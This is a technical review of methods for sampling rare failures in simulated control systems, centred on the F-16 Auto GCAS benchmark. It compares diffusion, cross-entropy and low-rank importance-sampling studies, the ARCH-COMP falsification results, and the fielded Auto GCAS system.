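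Heidlauf and colleagues asked whether a recovery can be guaranteed from every starting state in a given set. Their usual dive starts at 3,600 ft and 540 ft/s, with the aircraft rolled 45 degrees and pitched down 72 degrees. Some test cases widen these starting values to ranges, such as any roll from 0 to 45 degrees. Others shift the centre of gravity by up to 25 percent or change the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55 percent. One range of pitch angles θ, from −108 to −72 degrees, includes a vertical dive. The equations for roll and yaw divide by cos θ, so they are undefined at exactly −90 degrees.

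This version is deterministic, and a single crash disproves the guarantee for a set of starting states. Heidlauf and colleagues also suggested mapping the boundary between states from which the recovery works and states from which it doesn't. An aircraft could use such a map in flight to decide when to start the recovery.

In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) treated five starting conditions as random and sampled combinations that were both likely and dangerous. Their method also repairs the design by alternating between finding dangerous starts and adjusting a neural network controller, which has about 1,800 parameters, to handle them.

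Delecki and colleagues objected in their 2023 paper that existing methods searched for failures over only a small range of initial conditions. That paper didn't include the F-16, but the group's two 2024 papers did. Both keep the starting state fixed and randomize the sensor readings at every time step. This partly follows the 2018 paper's suggestion of sensor and actuator models as possible improvements. Bak's code still has perfect actuators, which move the control surfaces instantly to their commanded positions.

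The change also shifted the useful question from whether a crash is possible to how probable one is. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some sequence of errors would almost certainly cause a crash.

### Three noisy versions

| | Diffusion study, 2024 | SPAIS study, 2024 | Low-rank study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting altitude | 600 ft | 578 ft | 950 ft |
| Starting pitch | 30° down | 27° down | About 30° down, varying by 2.9° |
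| Starting roll | 20° | 22° | 0°, varying by 8.6° |
| Readings with noise | Three angles and three rates | Three angles and three rates | Roll and pitch angles |
| Size of noise | Not stated | Not stated | Drift of 0.57° per step |
| Disturbance dimension | 1,200 | 1,200 | 202 |
| Failure | Hits the ground | Hits the ground | Hits the ground or stalls |
| Failure probability | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ |
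| Time to spare (rough estimate) | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |

The last row is the time left for the initial delay, the roll and the build-up to full g, calculated with the formula above. The speed is assumed to be 540 ft/s because none of the three papers gives one.

Delecki and colleagues ran ten million simulations of the diffusion study's version, which took 4.7 days on one processor core, or about 41 milliseconds per run. The SPAIS version starts 22 ft lower but has a lower failure probability. The estimate of spare time suggests this is because its dive is 3 degrees shallower, which adds more time than the lower start removes. The noise may also differ between the two versions, but neither paper states how large it is.

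Of the six noisy readings, the controller's inner loop uses the three rotation rates but none of the three angles. The recovery logic needs the roll angle to tell when the wings are level and the pitch angle to tell when the nose is up. Errors in the rates therefore move the control surfaces incorrectly, while errors in the angles make the autopilot change stages at the wrong time. In the SPAIS study, Delecki and colleagues found crashes in which roll angle errors delayed the pull-up.

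Neither part of the controller seems to use the yaw angle. If so, 200 of the 1,200 random values have no effect, and the problem is somewhat easier than its dimension suggests.

The 2025 version has the most time to spare but also the highest failure probability. Its sensor errors drift, with each error equal to the previous one plus a random change with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. The 202 random values are apparently two for the starting angles and two for each of 100 time steps. By the last step, the typical error has grown to 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of 0.01 radians, their average over 100 steps would typically be only 0.001 radians.

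The 2025 version also counts a stall as a failure. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack is too high for air to flow smoothly over it. The study sets the limit at 25 degrees. The aircraft can therefore fail in two quite different ways, by hitting the ground if the pilot pulls up too late or by stalling if the pilot pulls up too hard.

### Mixtures with fewer parameters

Kruse and colleagues designed the 2025 version to test a new kind of proposal distribution for importance sampling. A common proposal distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, each with a full covariance matrix that describes how every pair of disturbances varies together. With 202 disturbances, each matrix has 20,503 distinct entries.

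Failures usually have far fewer modes than the disturbance has dimensions, so Kruse and colleagues assume that a few directions are enough to describe each component of the mixture. They write a disturbance sequence as

x = Wz + μ + ε

where z contains only 8 random numbers, the matrix W spreads them over all 202 dimensions, μ is the component's mean, and ε is independent noise with the same variance σ² in every dimension. The covariance is then σ²I + WWᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This requires 1,617 numbers, less than a tenth as many as the full matrix. The probability density still has an exact formula, which importance weights need.

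The saving matters because each round has little data. Both kinds of mixture have eight components, which are fitted to about 2,000 of every 10,000 samples. If the components share these equally, each gets 250, barely more than the number of dimensions. A full covariance matrix fitted to so few samples captures chance patterns in them. In its narrowest direction, the fitted spread would be only about a tenth of the true spread.

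The study fitted both kinds of mixture with the cross-entropy method and with sequential importance sampling, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to move a population of samples gradually toward failure and then fits the mixture to them. It ran 50 trials of each combination of mixture and method on each problem.

### Results on two artificial systems

Two of the three test systems were artificial:

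- **Branches** is a formula with four equally likely failure modes. A sample fails if the sum of its values, divided by the square root of their number, is beyond 3.5 in either direction. It also fails if the same is true after the signs of half the values are reversed.
- **The Duffing oscillator** is a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches, with a random force shaking it. A run fails if the weight is more than 0.1 m to one side or 0.06 m to the other after two seconds.

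The table gives the average relative error of the estimated failure probability and its spread.

| System and dimension | Low-rank, cross-entropy | Low-rank, sequential | Full, cross-entropy | Full, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, 40 | −0.024 ± 0.018 | −0.043 ± 0.096 | −0.997 ± 0.006 | −0.053 ± 0.593 |
| Branches, 60 | 0.001 ± 0.027 | −0.003 ± 0.045 | −0.999 ± 0.002 | 0.204 ± 2.100 |
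| Oscillator, 100 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.008 ± 0.050 | −0.999 ± 0.000 | −0.823 ± 0.259 |
| Oscillator, 200 | 0.004 ± 0.031 | −0.003 ± 0.079 | −0.999 ± 0.000 | −0.999 ± 0.001 |

The low-rank mixtures worked very well here, needing only 30,000 runs with the cross-entropy method. On the 40-dimensional Branches problem, plain simulation would need about 100 times as many runs for the same spread. The method's average relative error of −0.024 on that problem is mostly due to an error in the study's Monte Carlo reference, which was 9.55 × 10⁻⁴. The exact failure probability, calculated from the normal distribution, is 9.30 × 10⁻⁴, and the method's average error against that value is about 0.2 percent.

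### Results on the F-16

Every method underestimated the F-16's failure probability:

| Method | Relative error | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage | Share of bins that differ | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, cross-entropy | −0.492 ± 0.624 | 292.7 ± 4.8 | 0.517 ± 0.177 | 0.936 ± 0.044 | 69,000 |
| Low-rank, sequential | −0.642 ± 0.207 | 297.6 ± 2.5 | 0.601 ± 0.042 | 0.961 ± 0.029 | 158,800 |
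| Full, cross-entropy | −0.999 ± 0.000 | 329.5 ± 58.5 | 0.654 ± 0.341 | 0.981 ± 0.023 | 108,600 |
| Full, sequential | −0.998 ± 0.000 | 288.8 ± 1.1 | 0.893 ± 0.021 | 0.975 ± 0.021 | 171,600 |

The negative log-likelihood is lower when a method's samples are more plausible under the disturbance model. For the fifth column, the study divides the reference failures into bins and counts the bins whose share of the method's samples differs significantly from their share of the reference failures, so a good method scores near zero.

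The best method's estimates were 49 percent too low on average and varied widely between trials. Plain simulation would have done better. In 69,000 runs, it would produce about 42 failures, giving a typical error of 15 percent with no tendency to underestimate. On this problem, the low-rank mixtures are clearly better than the full ones, but the experiment doesn't show that either is worth using. They would have a better chance of beating plain simulation if failures were much rarer.

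### High coverage with a useless estimate

Both full mixtures produced only stalls, including the one fitted by the sequential method, which had the highest coverage. The low-rank mixtures produced both stalls and crashes into the ground.

Kruse and colleagues measured coverage using distances between disturbance sequences, which hardly depend on how a flight fails. Two independent sequences of 202 standard normal numbers are typically about 20 units apart, give or take 1. If the disturbances in a failing run differ from ordinary noise by a shift of 3.4 units in one direction, the typical distance increases by only about 0.3 units. A sequence that causes a crash is therefore hardly any closer to other crash sequences than to those that lead to stalls or even safe runs.

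Under that assumption, a sampler can get a high coverage score even if nearly all its samples are safe. For example, drawing 1,000 samples straight from the disturbance model, which rarely produces failures, would give an estimated coverage of about 0.77 with 1,000 reference failures and k = 5. Kruse and colleagues don't give their settings, so this figure isn't directly comparable with theirs.

The likelihood results support the same conclusion. Ordinary noise in 202 dimensions has an average negative log-likelihood of 286.6. The method with the highest coverage scored 288.8, the closest to that average of the four methods. Its samples looked much like ordinary noise, as did most of each reference failure.

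A method that never samples a ground collision omits the probability of ground collisions from its estimate. However, this alone would explain an error of −0.998 only if stalls made up about 0.2 percent of failures. Kruse and colleagues don't report the split between stalls and ground collisions.

Results on the artificial systems suggest that missed modes explain only part of the error. On Branches, a method that found only one of the four equal modes would have a relative error of −0.75, but the full mixture fitted by the cross-entropy method had errors of −0.997 and −0.999. On the 200-dimensional oscillator, the same method had a coverage of 0.945 and an error of −0.999.

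A likely cause is that the full mixtures were too narrow in many directions. If a proposal's spread is 30 percent too small in all 202 dimensions, a typical importance weight is too low by a factor of about 800 million. The average would still be correct over infinitely many samples, because extremely rare samples have enormous weights. A batch of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate comes out close to zero every time. That would also explain why the estimates varied so little between trials.

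The share of differing bins was a better warning than coverage, because it was above 0.93 for all four methods on the F-16. Kruse and colleagues plan to develop scores that compare both disturbances and trajectories, which should make missing failure modes easier to detect.

Other researchers are trying to stop methods from missing modes in the first place. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, replace the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn simple noise into more complicated distributions whose probabilities can still be computed. Their training objective pushes the mixture components apart so that they don't all settle on the same failure mode, and it doesn't require knowing the number of modes in advance.

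## Comparing methods on all four problems

Researchers use these four problems to compare methods mostly for practical reasons. The code is free. Gymnasium and HighwayEnv supply the pendulum, lander and intersection, and Heidlauf and colleagues published the F-16 in MATLAB and Python. One run takes 15 to 60 milliseconds. The disturbance dimension is 100 for the pendulum, 96 for the intersection, 400 for the lander and 1,200 for the F-16, so researchers can see whether a method gets worse as the search space grows. The pendulum and lander each have two known failure modes, which makes it easy to check whether a method has missed one. Failures are common enough that researchers can use plain simulation to collect the reference set needed to compute density and coverage.

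In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the first version of the diffusion study, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) compared their new method, DiFS, with two older methods on all four problems.

### How DiFS trains

Each training example for the diffusion model is a disturbance sequence x₀, paired with the robustness r of the run it produced. The training program adds noise to the sequence in K small steps:

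xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ ε

where ε is standard normal noise and βₖ sets how much of it enters at step k. After the last step, almost nothing of the original sequence is left. A neural network μ learns to undo each step when given the noisy sequence, the step number and the robustness:

xₖ₋₁ = μ(xₖ, k, r) + √βₖ ε

To generate a new sequence, the program starts from pure noise, picks a value of r, and works back from step K to step 1.

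This suits Gaussian disturbances particularly well. If they are independent with unit variance, adding noise by the formula above leaves their distribution unchanged. An ordinary safe sequence already looks like pure noise, so the network only has to learn how failing sequences differ from noise.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model p(x), simulate them, and train the network on all of them. Set a threshold at the α-quantile of their robustness, where α is 0.3 for the F-16 and 0.5 for the other problems.
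2. Pick 10,000 robustness values at random between outright failure and the threshold, and generate one sequence for each.
3. Simulate these sequences and record the robustness they actually produce.
4. Add the results to the stored data, and retrain on every stored run at or below the threshold that applied when the round began.
5. Lower the threshold to the α-quantile of the latest batch, and return to step 2 unless it has reached the failure threshold.

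If each round merely halved the probability of being below the threshold, it would take about 12 rounds to reach failure on the pendulum and 21 on the lander, but the simulation budgets allow only 5 and 10 batches. DiFS can finish sooner because it conditions its network on robustness values lower than most of those observed so far, and the network extrapolates to them.

The stopping rule also affects the scores. With α at 0.5, training ends once half of the latest batch fails, so the settings partly explain a sampler failure rate somewhat above 50 percent.

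DiFS doesn't use the disturbance model p(x) after the first batch. The cross-entropy method and SPAIS use importance weights to keep their samples tied to p(x), but DiFS trains on its own output without weights. The algorithm therefore has no way to correct the network if it drifts toward unusually improbable failures. Checking that it doesn't drift far requires comparing its failures with reference failures.

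### Baselines and scoring

One baseline is the cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians, which could represent two failure modes. The other is adaptive stress testing, trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Every method had 50,000 simulations for the pendulum and 100,000 for each of the other problems. Delecki and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds, then drew 1,000 samples from each trained method and compared them with 1,000 reference failures per problem. They compared trajectories rather than disturbances, which avoids the problem that made coverage misleading in the 2025 low-rank study of the F-16.

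The figure after ± in the table is the spread over the five seeds, and the last column is the average running time.

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Sampler failure rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | DiFS | 0.872 ± 0.068 | 0.901 ± 0.042 | 0.795 ± 0.091 | 2.9 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.453 ± 0.134 | 0.473 ± 0.004 | 0.599 ± 0.036 | 0.2 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.578 ± 0.001 | 0.116 ± 0.021 | 0.337 ± 0.078 | 2.6 |
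| Intersection | DiFS | 0.907 ± 0.117 | 0.879 ± 0.032 | 0.568 ± 0.002 | 20.2 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.746 ± 0.204 | 0.064 ± 0.026 | 0.877 ± 0.058 | 3.5 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.367 ± 0.024 | 0.049 ± 0.011 | 0.851 ± 0.086 | 26.8 |
| Lander | DiFS | 0.653 ± 0.065 | 0.876 ± 0.043 | 0.667 ± 0.071 | 7.2 |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 0 | 0.7 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.113 ± 0.082 | 0.031 ± 0.016 | 0.912 ± 0.065 | 9.2 |
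| F-16 | DiFS | 0.886 ± 0.031 | 0.981 ± 0.005 | 0.687 ± 0.035 | 7.6 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.742 ± 0.361 | 0.341 ± 0.359 | 0.424 ± 0.411 | 0.7 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.156 ± 0.302 | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.410 ± 0.489 | 12.9 |

DiFS has the highest density and coverage on every problem. Its F-16 coverage of 0.981 is about what an exact sampler would get. Its weakest score is a density of 0.653 on Lunar Lander, where many of its failures are less typical than the reference failures.

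At the intersection, both baselines have a higher sampler failure rate than DiFS, so that metric alone would rank DiFS last, but the baselines' coverage is only about 5 or 6 percent. Adaptive stress testing shows the same pattern on the lander, where 91 percent of its samples fail but its coverage is 3 percent.

The cross-entropy method's coverage on the pendulum is close to one half, with a spread of only 0.004. These values are consistent with each seed finding falls in only one direction, as a cross-entropy method did in the SPAIS study.

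On the F-16, results for adaptive stress testing differed greatly between seeds. Its sampler failure rate averaged 0.410 with a spread of 0.489, nearly the widest possible for that average, so training probably worked almost perfectly on about two seeds and failed on the other three. The cross-entropy method also varied widely. With only five seeds, one more successful or failed run would change these averages a lot, but not enough to explain DiFS's lead in coverage.

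The June 2024 paper contains at least one mistake. It reports DiFS's coverage on the two-dimensional toy problem as 0.980 in the main results but 0.839 in the appendix, for what appears to be the same experiment, since the density and sampler failure rate are identical. Even the lower figure is far above the baselines, at 0.257 and 0.108.

### Constant pushes and constant offsets

Delecki and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of samples varies most, to identify the constant torques behind the pendulum's failures and the constant sensor offsets behind the lander's. They found two clusters of failing disturbances on each of these problems but no separate clusters for the intersection or the F-16, so only the pendulum and lander directly test whether a method finds several kinds of disturbance.

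Constant disturbances follow naturally from assuming independent Gaussian noise. A sequence is more likely when the sum of its squared values is smaller, and for a fixed total push, that sum is smallest when every step contributes equally. A total of 10 spread evenly over 100 steps has a sum of squares of 1. Putting the whole push in one step raises the sum to 100, which makes the sequence far less likely. When a system fails because small errors accumulate, most of its failures will therefore look like ordinary noise with a slight bias.

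The bias can be too small to notice in a single time step. If failure depended only on the total, the pendulum's failure probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ would correspond to an average push of just under 0.3 N·m, or about 0.4 standard deviations. For the lander, the bias would be about a quarter of a standard deviation in each reading.

This makes the problems easier than their dimensions suggest. The lander has 400 random values per run, but much of the difference between failures and safe runs lies along one direction in that space. An engineer who suspected this could add a constant offset to the sensor readings, first positive and then negative, and would probably find both failure modes within a few dozen runs.

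It also casts some doubt on Delecki and colleagues' explanation for why DiFS won, which is that a diffusion model can represent more complicated distributions than the simple Gaussians of the cross-entropy method. Two Gaussians, one shifted in each direction, should describe the pendulum's failures quite well. The cross-entropy method used two and still seems to have missed one side. The problem is more likely the fitting, because if one Gaussian happens to produce more failures early on, the refitted mixture can stop covering the other side.

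### The falsification competition

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, differs in requiring only a single run that breaks each requirement. (The name comes from a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems.) Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) give the most recent results in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The scores are the number of successful trials and the mean and median number of simulations those trials needed.

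The competition includes the F-16 but none of the other three problems. The aircraft's altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. The tools can vary only the starting angles: roll from 36 to 51 degrees, pitch from 63 to 72 degrees nose-down, and yaw from −67.5 to −22.5 degrees. The sensors have no noise. Because the ground is flat, yaw shouldn't matter, so the search is effectively over two numbers, compared with 1,200 random values in the DiFS version.

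All four entries with F-16 results in 2026 found a crash in every trial, using an average of 45.9, 123.0, 147.0 and 388.5 simulations. Ψ-TaLiRo, the toolbox that averaged 123.0, used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results to decide where to try next. It began each search with 100 random simulations, so it needed about 23 guided ones on average.

It is unclear whether all of these tools did better than random search. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), a paper on tools that learn to generate tests, excluded any requirement from the 2023 competition that random search could break within 75 runs more than half the time. The F-16 stayed in, which suggests that fewer than about 0.9 percent of starts lead to a crash. If the share were 0.9 percent, random search would need about 110 runs on average, which is fewer runs than three of the four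 entries needed. If the true share is much lower, all four may have done much better than random search. A direct comparison would settle this, but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the F-16 among the problems on which nobody ran the competition's random baseline.

Knowing something about the system may help more than a clever search. The developers of one competing tool, ATheNA, studied the F-16 model and set the tool to favour a large initial roll and a steep dive. Those settings point to one corner of the allowed range, which a tester could try in a single run. GLLMPro, a new entrant in 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose test inputs. It had no F-16 result, but in all ten trials its first simulation broke a speed limit requirement for a car's automatic transmission. Random search never did this, presumably because it rarely holds the throttle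 down for long enough.

In 2025, one entry, apparently a tool called FReaK, crashed the F-16 in a single simulation every time. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), FReaK learns a linear approximation of the system, calculates which states it can reach, and solves for the run closest to failure. It needs at least one simulation to learn the approximation, so either that first run was a crash or the count omits it. A similar issue arose in the 2019 competition, where the most successful tool needed only one simulation on some problems "after training", as Corso and colleagues noted in their 2020 survey. They suggested comparing running times as well. In 2026, the organisers still listed a related measure for a future edition.

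Competition entrants are also asked for probabilistic guarantees, but only Part-X supplied them, and its results are worrying. It found no F-16 crash in ten trials and gave zero as the 95 percent upper bound on the share of starting conditions that fail, even though every other entry found crashes. On one of the transmission requirements, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, after about 67 simulations on average, and still reported an upper bound of zero. Khandait and colleagues publish these figures without analysing them.

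The organisers check many submitted failures by running them again, but their checking tool doesn't yet support the F-16. They declared no winner, partly because some tools need tuning for each experiment and many were entered in only part of the competition. The results show that current tools can easily find one crash from a bad starting position, but they give little evidence of which tools would find rare failures caused by sensor noise, or find more than one kind of failure.

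### Is the DiFS comparison fair?

The baselines were designed for other goals. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so its low coverage is not surprising. A test of that goal would compare the probability of the most likely failure each method found, which the DiFS results don't include. The cross-entropy method mainly estimates failure probabilities, and the study doesn't report any estimates. Another reasonable goal is to find rare sequences of operating modes, whether or not they break a requirement, as *Finding unknown unknowns using cyber physical system simulators* (2025) does. For the F-16, that could mean an autopilot switching between rolling and pulling up in an unusual order.

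Different goals don't excuse all of the results, though. The cross-entropy method found no lander failures, which is useless for any purpose. Adaptive stress testing apparently failed to find F-16 crashes on more than half of its seeds. An engineer who wants to fix the pendulum's controller needs to know that the pendulum can fall both ways, whatever the search method was meant to optimise. A method that misses a known failure mode on a problem this simple has a defect, and it would be strange to trust it to find unknown modes in a larger system.

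A second concern is that the group that built DiFS also ran the comparison and chose the controllers, noise levels and failure thresholds. Its members also helped develop adaptive stress testing, so they had the expertise to run that baseline properly. Still, they evidently tried more than one setting for DiFS, since they say that the harder problems benefited from a larger budget and a smaller α, although a full search over its settings would have taken too much computation. They don't report similar adjustments for the baselines, and the equal budgets don't count any trial runs.

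The choice of covariances could greatly affect how well the cross-entropy baseline performs. In the 2025 low-rank study, replacing full covariances with simpler ones reduced the average error on one 200-dimensional problem from 99.9 percent to less than 1 percent. Delecki and colleagues don't specify the covariances of their two Gaussians. A better version might have found lander failures, so the blank row in the table is evidence only against this implementation of the cross-entropy method.

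The comparison also leaves out plain simulation with the same budget. The table below shows estimated results for plain simulation, based on the June 2024 paper's failure probabilities and the simulation speeds on one processor core.

| Problem | Failures expected within the budget | Time to find 1,000 failures | DiFS training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 or 11 | 20 hours | 2.9 hours |
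| Intersection | 20 | 3.5 days | 20.2 hours |
| Lander | 0.06 | about 460 days | 7.2 hours |
| F-16 | 10 | 4.7 days | 7.6 hours |

Twenty genuine failures at the intersection would cover about 9 percent of the variety in the reference set. Both baselines covered less with 1,000 samples each. For coverage, at least, an engineer would have done better to use the 100,000 runs for plain simulation than for either baseline.

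The table also shows that three of the problems have little need for a faster method. For the pendulum, intersection and F-16, an ordinary 16-core computer running plain simulations could collect 1,000 failures in about the time DiFS took on a machine with a graphics card, or less. This is hard to avoid, because any problem with a Monte Carlo reference is one that Monte Carlo can solve. The lander is the exception, because DiFS learned in about seven hours to produce failures similar to the reference ones. That result is better evidence for DiFS than the other three combined, although many real systems are meant to fail far less often than the lander.

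### Later comparisons

Later studies from the same group changed both the problems and the scores. SPAIS, from December 2024, used new versions of the pendulum and the F-16 and measured errors in the failure probability, which density and coverage don't measure. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues let the starting positions at the intersection vary, and the diffusion model's advantage shrank. Its sampler failure rate ranged from 0.5 to 21 percent, compared with 57 percent in the 2024 version. The cross-entropy method, now with a single Gaussian, covered 24 to 48 percent of the failures in the three directions where it found any, compared with 6 percent in 2024. The two versions differ too much to say why its coverage changed, but the change is large enough that the method shouldn't be judged on either version alone.

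On the commercial truck software that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026, DiFS's sampler had a failure rate of 3.1 percent, far below its rate on any of the four small problems. DiFS still found more varied failures than adaptive stress testing did on this larger system, but it was less efficient than on the small problems.

Neither the SPAIS study nor the low-rank study included DiFS, so the group's three newest methods have not all been ranked together. A direct comparison would be especially useful on the lander, because it is the only one of the four problems where plain simulation is not competitive.

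## From the simulated F-16 to real aircraft

The F-16 problem is based on a real system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). By the end of 2014, the US Air Force had installed it on all its operational F-16 Block 40 and 50 fighters. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, for example because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

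### How the fielded system works

*Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the system's software, which twelve times a second predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery. The software gets the aircraft's position and motion from GPS and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The designers avoided radar because its emissions could reveal the aircraft to an enemy.

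The software then compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map, which gives ground height at points about 90 metres apart. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, divides it into distance bands, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This turns the three-dimensional map into a profile of height against distance. If the predicted path meets the profile plus a safety buffer, the software starts the recovery.

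Keeping the highest point makes the calculation fast, but in canyons the software could treat a point on the wall as ground directly ahead, which stopped pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers narrowed the scan for deliberate low flying. This reduced the unwanted recoveries but also weakened the protection.

The recovery manoeuvre is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, or less at low speeds, where the wings can't produce that much force. If the aircraft is banked at 90 degrees or less, it rolls and pulls at the same time. If it is banked further, it rolls first and starts to pull as it passes 90 degrees.

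The designers followed three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last for two reasons. A system that takes control on bad information could itself fly the aircraft into a hill, so a monitor puts Auto GCAS on standby if the navigation data become unreliable. Pilots would also turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

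The Air Force ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what counts as interrupting. Test pilots triggered automatic recoveries at lower and lower heights and rated how anxious each one made them. They considered a recovery a nuisance if it began with more than 1.5 seconds of "time available", the time left before a recovery would come too late. The system therefore has to wait until no more than 1.5 seconds remain. In a 30-degree dive at the benchmark's usual speed of 540 ft/s, an aircraft descends about 400 ft in that time.

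### Flight tests and saves

Auto GCAS saved an experimental F-16 in 1995, long before the system entered service. A fault in the aircraft's automated bombing system had sent it into a 5-g barrel roll toward the ground from 500 ft. Auto GCAS began to recover at 420 ft, and the aircraft levelled out at 290 ft. The pilot reacted half a second later than the software. Engineers calculated that this delay would have lowered the bottom of the recovery by 475 ft, to 185 ft below ground. The difference was so large because the aircraft was rolling upside down while pulling hard, which steepened its dive.

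The main test programme ran from 2007 to 2010 and included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries. The team covered nine categories of past F-16 crashes in 48 of the flight tests and concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98 percent of those accidents.

Even a programme this large can't measure a very small failure probability. If all 1,670 recoveries had succeeded, and were independent draws from the same conditions, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability was below 0.18 percent. The simulated F-16s in the two 2024 studies have failure probabilities 16 to 27 times lower than this limit. To rule out the higher of the two, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the Air Force would have needed about 27,000 recoveries without a failure. This is a good reason to use simulation, if the simulator is accurate enough.

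In the latest dated official count, from November 2022, the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety said that 15 people were alive because of the system (Cremedas, 2022, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES*). The count covers 11 F-16s and three F-22s, though the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considered only one of the F-22 cases a definite save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and adding the three F-22 pilots gives the same total. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft for the F-16. One of those saved was a student pilot from an allied country who, according to Edwards AFB, had lost consciousness under high g-force.

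These counts don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent, but we can roughly compare the rate of saves with the earlier rate of crashes. From 2000 to 2013, the US military lost 17 F-16s in crashes that Suplisson classes as preventable by Auto GCAS, or about 1.2 a year. The 11 F-16 saves by November 2022 came over about eight years, or 1.4 a year. The two rates should be similar if the system is preventing most of these crashes. The evidence is weak, though, because the amount of flying may have changed and some of the pilots might have recovered without help.

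Other forces are now adopting the system. The US Navy rejected an automatic system for its Super Hornets because it couldn't justify the cost of verifying the software, but it will now begin installing Auto GCAS, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Taiwan asked the United States to install the system sooner after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and new flight control software has been in testing since July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel's defence ministry signed a contract in December 2026 to equip its F-16s with the system, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

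### The benchmark and the aircraft compared

The table compares the fielded system with the benchmark that Heidlauf and colleagues published in 2018.

| | Benchmark | Fielded system |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Flat | Terrain map with points about 90 m apart |
| Start of recovery | After a short wait | When the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer |
| Order of manoeuvre | Levels the wings, then pulls up | Rolls and pulls together if banked 90 degrees or less |
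| Strength of pull | Command of 5, which a pilot would feel as 6 g | 5 g, or less at low speed |
| Sensors | Perfect; later studies added random noise | GPS and inertial sensors, with a monitor that can suspend the system |
| Control surfaces | Move instantly | Take time to move |
| Recovering too early | No penalty | Breaks the second design rule |
| Pilot | None | Can override the system |

Some of these differences affect which failures a search can find. For example, the SPAIS study's crashes from a delayed pull-up depend on the benchmark's autopilot waiting until it measures the wings as level. The simulated aircraft started at 22 degrees of roll, an angle at which the fielded system would start pulling up immediately, so this failure probably wouldn't occur in the same form on the real aircraft.

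The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of the real problem, deciding when to act. By the rough estimate given earlier, the two 2024 versions start with only 1.1 and 1.4 seconds to spare. The real system would already be allowed to intervene at that point, so these versions test only whether the aircraft can carry out a late recovery.

A designer could make crashes almost impossible by starting every recovery several seconds early. Pilots would reject that design, but without a penalty for acting early, the benchmark would reward it.

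In 2012, NASA tested a similar system on a small drone that could escape by climbing straight ahead, turning left or turning right. Suplisson reports no nuisance recoveries when all three options were available. When the testers disabled the turns, the system repeatedly interrupted the flight, because a climb over high ground has to start much earlier than a turn away from it. Counting only crashes as failures would miss this difference.

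Finally, the benchmark varies only the noise in the aircraft's angles and rotation rates, so it can't produce failures caused by a bad terrain map. An older terrain database that the Auto GCAS developers rejected had height errors of hundreds of feet, and in some places more than a thousand. A 5-g recovery from a 30-degree dive at the benchmark's speed loses only about 300 ft, so an error of that size could easily cause a crash. The fielded system uses better data from a Space Shuttle radar mission, but the first version of those data was also unsuitable because it had gaps and false spikes.

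### A safety filter on the X-62 VISTA

More direct evidence about simple aircraft models comes from flight tests of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomous flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of a safety filter called Guardrails. A safety filter sits between the pilot and the flight computer and changes commands that would break a limit. The tests covered 14 planned scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base from 9 to 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

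The filter relies on a model with eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor N, which is the g-force the pilot feels. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass with zero angle of attack and zero sideslip. Three of its equations show how simple it is:

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ)

dh/dt = V sin θ

dN/dt = (N_command − N)/τ

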